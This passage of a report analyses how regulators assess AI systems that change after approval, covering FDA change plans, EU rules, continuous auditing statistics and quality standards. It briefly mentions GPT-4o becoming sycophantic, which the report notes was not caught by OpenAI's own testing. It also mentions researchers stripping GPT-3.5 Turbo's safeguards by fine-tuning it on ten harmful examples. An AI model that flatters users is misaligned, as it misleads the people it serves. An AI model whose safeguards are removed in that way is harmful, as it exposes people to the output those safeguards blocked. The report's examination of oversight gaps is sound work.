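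The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on 4 December 2024. Healthcare Dive reported that AI devices on the market were still locked at that point. The current edition (2025) has the same title. National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates it to 18 August 2025 and calls the December text "initial guidance", although that text had already replaced the draft. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, the current edition keeps the plan's three parts and gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

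The guidance is only a recommendation, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a maker departs from the plan, the device generally counts as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can have it seized. Unlike the exemption in Article 43(4), the guidance explicitly covers both systems that update themselves and systems that people retrain. The FDA says it will consider plans for automatic updates, but regards them as more complex and suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go.

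### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker must state how often it expects to update the device, whether the updates are automatic, and whether every customer gets the same version. A hospital's copy may adapt to its own patients, but the maker must state in the plan which local conditions justify the adaptation.

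Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, support for new scanners and some new inputs, such as the patient's age. The device must keep its intended use. The official text allows a maker to improve the device for a group within the population the FDA originally authorised, such as patients with a particular disorder, but extending it to patients outside that population requires a new application. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* describes this more broadly, listing the addition of a new subpopulation as an acceptable change.

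The modification protocol describes how the maker will carry out each change, including how it will collect and separate data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria, and release the update to users. A table links each change to the methods that apply to it, so a reviewer can check that every change has a test.

The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, how the changes affect one another, and what happens if the maker carries out all of them.

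In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes, and its plan allows the maker to retrain it for higher sensitivity and add support for more X-ray machines. The maker then uses the same images to train the program to detect collapsed lungs, which it does just as accurately. The maker must still submit a new application because the plan did not include that function.

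### A plan for a device that reads lung scans

The program Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the first update under that plan. Some of them work for IMVARIA, which makes the program.

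| Part of the plan | What it meant for version 2 |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | Add a second neural network that also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and fall back on version 1 when these are missing |
| Training data | The patients used to train version 1, none of whom are in the test set |
| Test data | 300 patients from two US centres, 83 of whom have the disease |
| Minimum performance | Sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, by a statistical test |
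| Comparison with version 1 | Neither rate may be worse by 10 percentage points or more, again by a statistical test |

The statistical test makes the minimum sensitivity of 30% stricter than it sounds. At the usual 5% level, a version has to find at least 33 of the 83 ill patients (40%) and clear at least 184 of the 217 others (85%). Version 1 found 34 and cleared 188, so a new version that found two fewer ill patients would have failed, although 10 percentage points alone correspond to about eight patients.

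Version 2 found 37 and cleared 191, so it passed. The two versions gave different answers for 10 of the 300 patients, and the totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement is not statistically significant. The test shows that version 2 is unlikely to be much worse than version 1, which is all the plan required.

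Suppose instead that version 2 had found only 31 ill patients. Under the FDA guidance, the company would have had to record the failure and keep version 1 in use. If an investigation shows that the failure had nothing to do with the plan, for example because some scan files were corrupted, the company may test again. This exception is fair, but the company carries out the investigation and has an interest in finding such a cause.

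The company could not have made the version acceptable by changing how it decides which patients are ill. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new application.

If a version fails, the company can also retrain the model and test it again on the same 300 patients. The FDA asks companies how they will avoid learning too much about test data they reuse, but lets each company propose its own method in its plan.

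Another weakness of Fibresolve's test data is that they come from a collection dating from 2005 to 2018, so comparing the two versions on them does not show how either performs on today's patients. A better plan would keep version 1 available and run both versions on recent scans. The comparison would still be fair, because both would be tested on the same patients, and it would also show whether version 1's performance had drifted. However, collecting recent scans with a confirmed diagnosis is expensive. Surgical tissue was available for nearly 95% of the patients in the existing set.

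Fibresolve gives a yes or no answer, which a tester can compare with the diagnosis. A device that writes a report in free text needs a grader, which may be a language model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders. A 2026 FDA discussion paper on generative AI devices suggests testing modified devices again on benchmarks, but does not say what evidence is necessary when the maker used an AI grader to choose the update. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes that the maker should document an independent clinical evaluation in that case. This makes sense, because an update chosen for its high scores from one grader will probably score well with that grader again, whether or not its reports are better for patients.

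### How many devices have plans

Few AI devices have a change plan so far. *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) counted these plans in FDA databases. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one.

Other counts are higher than the 43 plans that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) in 2024 alone. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. The 28 plans from 2024 and the 22 from 2025 add up to 50.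 The FDA's own records may explain part of the difference. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the public database did not match the device's summary, and the reviewers had to resolve the mismatch by hand.

Dabek and colleagues see the low number as a missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers nobody has identified yet. Many makers may also not want to retrain, as the interviews by Brecker and colleagues suggest.

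The public can see only part of each plan, because makers may keep trade secrets out of the published summaries. According to Eglovitch, 90% of the plans in the study by Dabek and colleagues had a public list of modifications, 83% a protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Acceptance criteria belong in the protocol, so at most 83% of the plans disclose measurable criteria there. The share could be much lower, since a summary can mention a protocol without giving any thresholds.

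The radiology review scored each device's public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance. Scores ranged from 0 to 8 and averaged 5. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring of performance, or how much drift would lead the maker to retrain. The FDA may have seen such figures in the full applications, but a hospital choosing between two devices can't tell from the summaries whether a plan allows sensitivity to fall by one percentage point or by ten.

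### Self-evolving machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, treats some learning systems more strictly than the AI Act does. A notified body must always assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", as well as such systems when they are built into a machine. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and it is disputed whether the term covers a model that was trained and then frozen before sale.

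If a frozen network counts as self-evolving, every detector like the forklift detector needs an outside assessment. If it does not, the detector counts only as a device for detecting people, and its maker can assess it internally by fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The AI Act's assessment procedures would not then require an outside assessment either, because the Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of the Act's Annex I.

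The wording favours the narrow reading, which excludes frozen models, because a frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image and so its behaviour does not evolve. The drafting history also supports this reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have covered all AI systems that ensure safety functions, but the final text replaced "AI systems" with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. Legislators could have kept the original wording if they had wanted to include every trained model.

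Supporters of the broad reading can argue that a network's behaviour evolves during training, and that the law mentions machine learning without saying when the learning must happen. They can also appeal to the law's purpose, because its preamble attributes the concern about these systems partly to their opacity and dependence on data. A frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning. Hardly any manufacturer would let a safety function learn while a machine is running, so under the narrow reading the rule would apply to very little.

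The narrow reading probably fits the text better, but it leads to an odd result. A manufacturer could retrain a detector every month and install the new version on every truck without triggering the rule, while a competitor whose detector made equally large adjustments by itself would need a notified body. In either case, somebody walking behind the truck needs the current version to have been tested. The FDA avoids this problem by asking for a plan and acceptance criteria in both cases.

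### Modifying a general-purpose model

A company that adapts another company's model may become responsible for the result. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment, but their providers have other duties, such as documenting how they trained the model.

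Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies one of these models becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the limit is 10²⁴, or roughly 700,000 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip.

Companies often do not publish how much computing power they used. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, it instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for other general-purpose models. For a general-purpose model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as the additional training data.

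This compute threshold, like the Act's threshold for systemic risk, is easy to apply but is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues (2023) removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by training it further on 10 harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 and used a negligible amount of compute.

The threshold makes more sense for assigning responsibility than for measuring risk. Without it, thousands of small companies that adapt a model to their own documents might have to work out whether they had become its provider. Light modifications can still fall under other rules. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, however little computing power the change requires.

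The result of the test can depend on whether successive modifications count as one. If a company modifies a model three times, using 20% of the original computing power each time, each modification is below the one-third threshold, but the total is 60%.

### When small changes add up

Pre-approval has a similar weakness. Even if each change under a plan is small and passes its test, after several years the product may have little in common with the one the regulator examined. Fibresolve's first update alone added a second neural network and three new inputs.

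Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 90% and its plan lets each update lose up to two percentage points. If the maker compares each version only with the one before, ten updates could reduce sensitivity to 70% without breaking the rule. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the latest version and the original. Under the comparison with the original, sensitivity cannot fall below 88%, apart from errors due to chance. The AI Act does not prescribe a baseline, so a provider that writes its own plan could choose to compare each version only with the previous one.

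Comparing each new version with a fixed baseline reveals declines only in what the maker measures. Suppose a group makes up 10% of ill patients, and the device's sensitivity falls from 90% to 45% for this group but rises from 90% to 95% for everyone else. Overall sensitivity is still 90%, so the new version passes. To prevent this, the plan would need separate limits for such groups and enough patients in each to test them. A test like Fibresolve's, with only 83 ill patients, would often miss a large decline in a small group.

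The baseline can also change. A 510(k) compares a new device with one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the law requires a comparison with the version the FDA cleared before any changes were made under the plan. But makers sometimes apply for a new clearance for a change the plan does not cover. The FDA then asks for a summary of the changes made so far, but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. Once the FDA clears the modified device, that version can serve as the comparison for later products. Several years of changes can therefore become part of the baseline, even if no regulator has examined the test results for each one.

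The impact assessment is meant to address accumulation by describing the combined effect of all the planned changes. However, the maker writes it before any of the new versions exist, so although it can show that two changes are likely to interfere with each other, it can't show what five rounds of retraining will do.

A numerical limit on total change would be a stronger safeguard. A plan could require a new review once the current version disagrees with the original on more than 10% of a fixed set of cases. Fibresolve's first update changed 3.3% of the answers, so at that rate the fourth update could be the first to cross the limit. However, improvements would count toward the limit too. If a later version found 90% of the ill patients in the test set instead of 41%, it would have to change the answers for at least 13% of all patients, even if it made no new mistakes. The limit would then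 delay a much better device until the FDA had reviewed it.

Expiry dates are simpler to apply. They require someone to review the whole product again after a set time, however its changes came about, but makers of devices that have hardly changed must pay for the review too. The FDA's guidance sets no expiry date for change plans. In the EU, a notified body's certificate under the AI Act lasts at most four years for the uses in Annex III and five years for AI in regulated products, so a biometric system that needed an outside assessment will eventually need another. Internal control produces no such certificate, so the provider of a hiring program can keep changing it under a plan that it wrote and approved itself, for as long as the program is on sale.

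## Continuous assessment of systems in use

An expiry date requires a product to be reassessed every few years. Continuous assessment shortens that interval to weeks or days. The verdict becomes a status, such as "conformant", that software renews using data from the system in use and withdraws when a measurement crosses its limit.

Vaccine storage already uses a form of continuous assessment. An inspector approves the refrigerator once, but a thermometer then records the temperature around the clock, and staff set the vaccines aside if they get too warm. AI systems are harder to monitor because no instrument measures their accuracy directly, so somebody has to find out which answers were right.

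### Why a fixed validity period suits AI poorly

The study by Brecker and colleagues, led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, is the most detailed account of practitioners' views on continuous assessment. The team interviewed 26 people, of whom 14 were technical specialists, eight were researchers and four were assessors. They labelled 529 transcript passages by topic and condensed them into eight problems that changing systems cause for assessors.

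Certificates usually last for a fixed term unless the product changes substantially. Data protection certificates under EU law, for example, last three years, with yearly checks. The interviewees objected that a fixed term takes no account of drift. One engineer could not think of "a single use case" in which the data would always stay the same.

Assessments also have little predictive power. Assessors can't test a system on next year's data, and if they simulate it, they have to guess which changes will matter. Results transfer badly between places too. Interviewees described companies that retrained a system for a new region, overlooked something local and had to go back to the old version.

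Brecker and colleagues recommend setting the validity period for each system according to how fast its inputs change and how much harm an error would do. Assessors should monitor the surroundings as well as the software, and should say openly that a certificate can't rule out failures in rare cases.

The interviews show what practitioners find difficult, but not how often certificates turn out to be wrong. Only four of the interviewees assess systems for a living, and the study didn't test any remedy. The advice against fixed periods is less convincing than the rest. To choose a period for one system, somebody has to predict how fast its surroundings will change, which the interviewees said nobody can do. Instacart, for example, would probably not have chosen a period that ended in March 2020. A fixed maximum period that monitoring can end early avoids that prediction and still offers some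 protection if the monitoring fails.

### The steps in ETSI's method

ETSI's technical specification TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), describes how to run such a scheme. One of its two worked examples is a program that forecasts sales for an online shop.

| Step | What happens | In the sales example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The provider collects the requirements that apply, from laws, standards, contracts and its own policies. Law takes precedence if they conflict | Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act |
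| Operationalisation | The provider turns them into risks, requirements, metrics, limits and measurements, in a file that software can read | A drift index of at most 0.20, checked daily and after every new version |
| Evidence | Software takes the measurements from logs, model files and data samples | It compares recent sales data with the training data |
| Analysis | Software compares the results with the limits | The index is 0.27 |
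| Report | The status changes, with links to the evidence | "Non-conformant (temporary)" |
| Follow-up | The provider corrects the fault, and the next cycle checks the correction | Retrain on recent data by 15 August |

An assessment cycle can start on schedule, when the provider releases a new version, or in response to an event such as drift, a fall in performance or a security anomaly. By comparison, ordinary audits take place every six to twelve months, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*.

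The machine-readable file matters most, because it contains all the human judgement. Regulators, customers or other interested parties review it at the start and again only after significant changes. The provider has to justify every limit in terms of the system's intended use, and state how often to check each requirement and how long to keep the evidence.

The file can also draw on a supplier's results. If a hiring program uses another company's language model, the provider's software can query the supplier's system to check whether the model still has its status. This would help with unannounced model updates, but only if suppliers offer such a connection. The nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined don't even let outsiders match a model to its published safety evaluation.

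ETSI describes three ways to use the reports. The provider can review them and record the status itself, or it can give an outside assessor access. In the third way, a certification body's software reads the evidence as it arrives and can automatically renew or revoke a "living certificate". The provider is then liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body is liable for running the assessment correctly.

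The specification organises an assessment but sets no limits for any quality. It relies on people being able to interpret the chosen requirements consistently and turn them into metrics for any type of AI system, which is difficult with a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy. In ETSI's other example, a customer support assistant may reveal personal data in up to 0.5% of its outputs and log entries because the provider's engineers documented that level as an acceptable risk, though a data protection authority might well disagree.

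In that example the measured rate is 0.3%, so the assistant passes. The sample report doesn't include the number of outputs scanned. If the software found three leaks in 1,000 outputs, the true rate could be as high as 0.78% at 95% confidence, well above the limit. ETSI requires providers to identify sources of uncertainty but only recommends that they quantify or otherwise document the variation.

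The sales example has a similar gap. The report records a fault because the index was too high "for three consecutive days", but the file specifies only a maximum of 0.20. Two assessors could disagree about whether the program stopped conforming on the first day or the third.

### Detecting a change

The drift index in the sales example is the population stability index, which compares the inputs a system receives now with those it learned from. The tester divides an input into bands. If *p* is a band's share of the training data and *q* its share today, the index is the sum over all bands of

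(*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*)

Suppose 30% of the CVs used to train a hiring program were short, 50% medium and 20% long. Applicants then start using chatbots, and the shares become 15%, 45% and 40%. The three terms are 0.104, 0.005 and 0.139, which add up to an index of about 0.25, above the limit of 0.20.

The index is more likely to exceed the same limit by chance at a company that receives fewer CVs. With ten equal bands and 50 CVs a day, it would exceed 0.20 on more than a third of days even if the applicants hadn't changed. With 1,000 CVs a day, that would almost never happen.

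Comparing inputs doesn't require correct answers, so it is fast and takes little work. But the program may rank longer CVs just as well as short ones, in which case the alarm is a false one. The index can also miss serious problems. An index based on the size and age of houses would hardly have changed when house prices moved in a way that lost Zillow money.

#### Adding up small signs

Where correct answers are available, the provider can track errors directly. A cumulative-sum chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small increases in errors that would each look like chance. Suppose a program normally makes five errors in 100 cases, and experts check 100 cases a week. Each week the provider subtracts seven from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches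 10.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 100 cases | 5 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 | 11 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 |

The chart raises an alarm in week 8. A simpler rule, which raises an alarm only when there are 12 or more errors in one week, would not have raised one in any week, although errors had nearly doubled since week 4. The chart also gives fewer false alarms. If the program kept its normal error rate, the chart would give a false alarm less than once in 17 years on average, and the simpler rule about once every four and a half years.

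#### Looking every day

False alarms add up when checks are frequent, just as false passes add up when a maker keeps resubmitting a system. If a daily check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 days is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A provider that withdrew its system at every alarm would almost certainly withdraw a good system within months.

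Waiting for three bad days in a row, as in ETSI's sales example, reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 1% if bad days are independent. Often they aren't. For example, a week-long sale could push the index up every day.

Sequential tests solve the problem of repeated looks more thoroughly. In one kind, the provider claims that the error rate is at most 5%, and an assessor starts with one imaginary euro and bets against the claim on every case. The stake doubles after an error and shrinks by about 5% after a correct answer. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the assessor can't expect to gain. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever reaching 20 euros is then at most one in 20. The assessor can therefore look after every case, for years, and reject the claim if the stake reaches 20 euros, with a total risk of a false alarm of at most 5%.

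If the true error rate is 10% from the start, the assessor reaches 20 euros after about 160 cases on average. The test is much slower if the program deteriorates later. After 1,000 cases at the normal error rate, the assessor has lost almost all of the euro and needs nearly 1,000 more cases to win it back. The cumulative-sum chart doesn't have this weakness because its total can't fall below zero, but it will eventually give a false alarm.

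ETSI doesn't specify which kind of test to use or how many false alarms are acceptable. A standard could leave the choice of test open, but it should limit both the rate of false alarms and the number of cases it takes to detect a given decline. Otherwise a provider could avoid alarms by choosing a test that rarely raises one.

### Post-market monitoring under Article 72

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of every high-risk system to monitor it after sale. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk, and the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. Some of the data can come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also monitor how the system works and keep any automatic logs they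 control for at least six months. Providers generally have 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities.

These duties also cover hiring programs, which no notified body keeps under surveillance. The duties could supply most of what ETSI's method needs. The monitoring plan could contain the metrics and limits, the logs would be the evidence, and the reports would keep the technical documentation up to date. The provider of a hiring program could have experts check 100 rankings a week and plot the errors on a chart like the one above.

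But Article 72 specifies no metric, limit or frequency, so a provider could try to satisfy it with a yearly review. ETSI acknowledges that the Act doesn't require continuous assessment, but expects future harmonised standards to require it.

A deployer may also delete logs before they are needed. An employer might not know how well a new employee performs until the first annual appraisal. By then, a deployer that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted the record of how the program ranked that person. A monitoring plan for such a system should specify a longer period, as far as data protection law allows.

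In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (2021), Jakob Mökander and colleagues saw the draft Act's two mechanisms as the beginnings of a Europe-wide system of AI auditing. They wanted legislators to turn vague concepts into verifiable criteria and to strengthen the safeguards around internal checks. Both recommendations still apply to hiring programs.

### Trials so far

Few trials of continuous auditing have been published. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) describes a proof of concept with a program that answers questions about medical images. The researchers partly applied a questionnaire that German notified bodies use for AI in medical devices, and showed how to turn such guidelines into measurements. This is evidence that the steps can work together, but a proof of concept can't show whether a living certificate would warn hospitals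 in time. The trial also isn't independent, because it comes from the Fraunhofer research organisation, whose FOKUS institute had a key role in writing the specification, according to Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*.

British trials have come closer to real use. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and the regulator try out ways to regulate medical AI. In the pilot, which ended in March 2025, the company Newton's Tree worked on a live monitoring dashboard for hospitals. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* lists the dashboard's three measures: the quality of the incoming data, the AI's outputs over time, and how often clinicians agree with the AI.

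Rising agreement between clinicians and the AI is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the AI has improved or that tired clinicians have stopped checking it. The MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) concluded that live monitoring could reveal such over-reliance. This is useful because many providers count on human review to catch errors.

The second phase ran until March 2026 with seven products. One was TORTUS, which listens to medical consultations and drafts the notes. Its developer wanted to know how often the drafts go beyond the product's purpose, for instance by adding invented content that could influence a diagnosis. According to the developer's account in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), a safeguard that removes invented content reduced the share of affected passages from 2.2% to 0.3% in simulated consultations,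 but only from 2.9% to 1.3% in real ones. A second safeguard, against users who try to misdirect the program, worked well in simulation but had little effect in practice, probably because real users rarely try to do this.

The results support monitoring, because the first safeguard performed considerably worse in use than the simulated test suggested. The field is still new. The developer wrote that no established mechanism existed for detecting when a product drifts from its intended purpose, and that detection relies largely on users reviewing the text. TORTUS is in the lowest class of medical device, so no outside body oversees its monitoring.

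None of these trials involved a certificate that customers relied on and that a bad measurement could revoke.

### Objections and replies

The correct answers needed to check a system in use often arrive late or never. A hospital may learn months later whether a scan showed cancer, and an employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. Providers can get answers sooner by paying experts to judge a random sample of cases. They can also monitor signs that don't require correct answers, such as a change in inputs. These methods work reasonably well for scans but less well for hiring, because the experts may miss the same things as the program.

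The provider controls the sensors and the logs, and it has a reason to delete records that would make it lose its certificate. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that the British government's new AI risk toolkit requires logging but not protection against tampering, and argues that records somebody could have altered are not evidence. According to the same paper, the AI Act's rules on conformity assessment also set no grade for the evidence.

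*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a tool that computes a digital fingerprint of the training data and the finished model, so an auditor can later confirm that neither has changed. But a fingerprint can't show whether the company left out a record from the beginning. An assessor could check for that by submitting its own unannounced cases through the ordinary interface and looking for them in the log.

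**A metric can stay steady while an unmeasured harm grows.** OpenAI's tests looked good while GPT-4o became sycophantic, and running the same tests more often would not have helped. Dorian Knoblauch of Fraunhofer FOKUS, who helped develop the continuous method, acknowledged the problem early on. His slides in *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* list among the method's limitations that the choice of metrics can be subjective and that some aspects of quality can't be measured.

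ETSI includes incident reports in the evidence, which helps with harms that people notice and report. To find other harms, somebody has to examine the system with an open mind from time to time. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends that the largest AI developers combine yearly reviews of the organisation, more frequent audits of the fastest-changing risks, and continuous monitoring where automation saves work. This combination seems right for smaller products too, though with fewer audits.

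**Users can't tell what a fluctuating certificate means.** If the support assistant's true leak rate is 0.4%, it stays within its 0.5% limit all year. But if the software scans 1,000 outputs a week, the assistant would still fail by chance in about 11 weeks out of 52, and its customers would soon ignore the status.

Large samples can make clinically unimportant changes statistically significant. With 100,000 scans before and after an update, a fall in sensitivity from 90.0% to 89.6% is statistically significant but may not matter clinically. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) found this difference between statistical significance and clinical importance in all three areas it studied, and recommends limits based on clinical relevance.

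Matching the response to the seriousness of the signal would also make the status steadier. In the scheme *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes, a minor signal triggers an automatic retest within four hours, a more serious one adds a human review within 48 hours, and only the most serious leads to a full reassessment. The customer would see a change in status only if the retest or review confirmed the problem.

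**Costs fall hardest on small firms.** Some of the people Brecker and colleagues interviewed said the expense of monitoring tools made certain uses of AI uneconomic. ETSI expects a provider to have monitoring infrastructure, auditing knowledge and a training programme before it starts. Expert judgement costs the same however many customers a firm has. At five minutes a case, checking 100 cases a week takes more than eight hours.

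ETSI replies that a company can reuse most of the set-up for similar systems, and shared tools could reduce the cost further. But the company would still have to pay for the experts, and no trial has measured what the method costs a small firm. The burden could at least depend on how dangerous the system is. Brecker and colleagues would let a company decide for itself whether reassessment is worth the money if its system sorts tomatoes by colour, but not if it makes hiring or credit decisions.

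### What a continuous result needs to carry legal weight

At present, a good result from continuous assessment gives a provider no presumption of conformity, because ETSI's document is a technical specification, not a harmonised standard. CEN and CENELEC could adopt the method in one of the standards they are writing for the AI Act, but the method would still need limits.

Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't conform must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A report marked "non-conformant" would be such a reason. Providers therefore take a legal risk by measuring often and gain no legal advantage when the results are good. This gives them an incentive to measure rarely or set generous limits. A presumption of conformity for providers that follow an approved monitoring plan would correct this imbalance.

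Automatic revocation doesn't fit the Act either. A notified body that finds a fault has to consider what is proportionate and may give the provider time to fix it. It must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal. Legislators would have to change these rules before software could suspend a certificate immediately. The software could instead alert the notified body, which would then decide. Providers of hiring programs have no certificate to lose, so alerts about those programs would have to go to a public authority.

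*Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) goes further and proposes a "continuously valid declaration of conformity". The idea is plausible, since the Act already requires providers to keep their declaration up to date. But a declaration that can change daily needs rules for when it lapses. If a chart raises an alarm in June about a decline that began in April, an employer has two months of rankings that may be wrong. Neither the Act nor ETSI's specification says whether the employer must reassess those applicants.

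## Assessing the developer's process or safety argument instead of a test score

A test score applies to one version of a system. An assessor can instead examine something that changes more slowly. This could be the developer's process, including how it tests a new version, who approves the release and what happens when users report a fault. It could also be a written argument that the system is safe, with evidence for each step.

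If a supplier replaces the language model inside the hiring program, the accuracy figure from the spring no longer applies, but the provider's procedure for testing a replacement still does. A safety argument also remains partly useful, because it shows which evidence came from the old model and needs replacing.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 require

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It requires top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess its risks and the effects of its AI systems on people and society. It chooses measures from the 38 listed in an annex and justifies any it leaves out. It must also audit itself at planned intervals, review the results and correct what went wrong.

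EN 18286 covers similar topics for a narrower purpose. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft, defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements. The published version numbers its clauses differently and may also differ in wording. Under the draft, a provider must translate the law into requirements for each system that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate. The provider must also write test plans that set its own criteria for accepting the results, using "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures", and describe the test conditions so that others can reproduce them.

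An auditor checks all this mainly by following records. At the hiring company, the auditor might pick one release from the past year and ask for its test plan. The auditor would then check whether the plan was finished before the results came in, whether the results were within the limits, whether the person who approved the release had the authority to do so, and whether the technical documentation describes this release or the previous one. The auditor would also interview engineers to find out whether they follow the procedure. Nobody can check every release, so the auditor judges the others on the assumption that the company treated them the same way.

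For a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an outside auditor examines the documents and then the practice, returns at least once a year, and repeats the full audit after three years. Under EN 18286, who does the checking depends on the AI Act's procedures. A notified body audits the provider of a face-recognition system that goes through Annex VII, while the provider of a hiring program checks itself.

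### Why the two standards have different legal effect

The Commission requested EN 18286 and cited it in October, so a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. In the draft, the presumption covers most of Article 17 (quality management system) and Article 72 (post-market monitoring). ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption because the Commission has not cited it.

ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft of EN 18286 define risk differently, and the difference matters in practice. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which companies usually relate to their own objectives. The draft of EN 18286 defines it as the probability and severity of harm, including interference with people's fundamental rights. A hiring program that wrongly rejects career changers may pose little risk to its provider under the first definition, because customers may never notice, but the risk is considerable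 under the second. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit could still reveal the problem, since the standard requires an assessment of effects on people, but the company has more freedom to decide how to respond.

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has already done much of the work that EN 18286 requires. The draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and the two standards have identical clauses on recording corrective actions.

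### The clauses on changes and monitoring

CEN-CENELEC's draft requires providers to control planned changes and to review the consequences of unintended ones. They must act if a change makes the system worse, creates a risk not accepted at the last conformity assessment, or exposes a gap in monitoring. Each version needs an identifier that links it to its own documentation.

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification. The draft's most useful rule requires a provider to validate smaller modifications too before releasing them. A similar rule would probably not have stopped OpenAI's sycophantic update, which did well in the company's own tests.

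Providers must also keep supplied components under the control of their quality management system. This could be difficult for a company that rents its language model from a supplier that offers no fixed versions.

For changes planned in advance, the draft describes nearly the same three parts as the FDA's change plans. But it only lists what the documentation "can" include, which in standards expresses a possibility, not a requirement, so a provider could conform to the draft with a vague plan. The annex that links the draft's clauses to the law also omits this clause, so even a careful plan would give the provider no presumption of conformity. The draft therefore doesn't settle how detailed a plan must be to exempt a change from reassessment.

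Monitoring must continue until the system is retired from use. Providers must collect information from logs, complaints and the organisations that use the system, and take account of feedback from affected people. They also need a procedure that defines, where applicable, what counts as a breach of their quality objectives. A breach might be a single event, several events within a set period or a drift beyond a tolerance. Such a definition would have settled when the program in ETSI's sales example stopped conforming. However, the draft sets no tolerance and no minimum frequency for checks, and it allows qualitative indicators as well as numbers.

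### How a conforming firm can sell a poor system

Suppose the hiring company writes down, before testing, that its program must agree with a panel of experts in at least 60% of cases. A new version scores 61%. The company runs the test as planned, has the right manager approve the release and updates the documentation. An auditor would find the records in order, even though the program disagrees with the experts about nearly two applicants in five.

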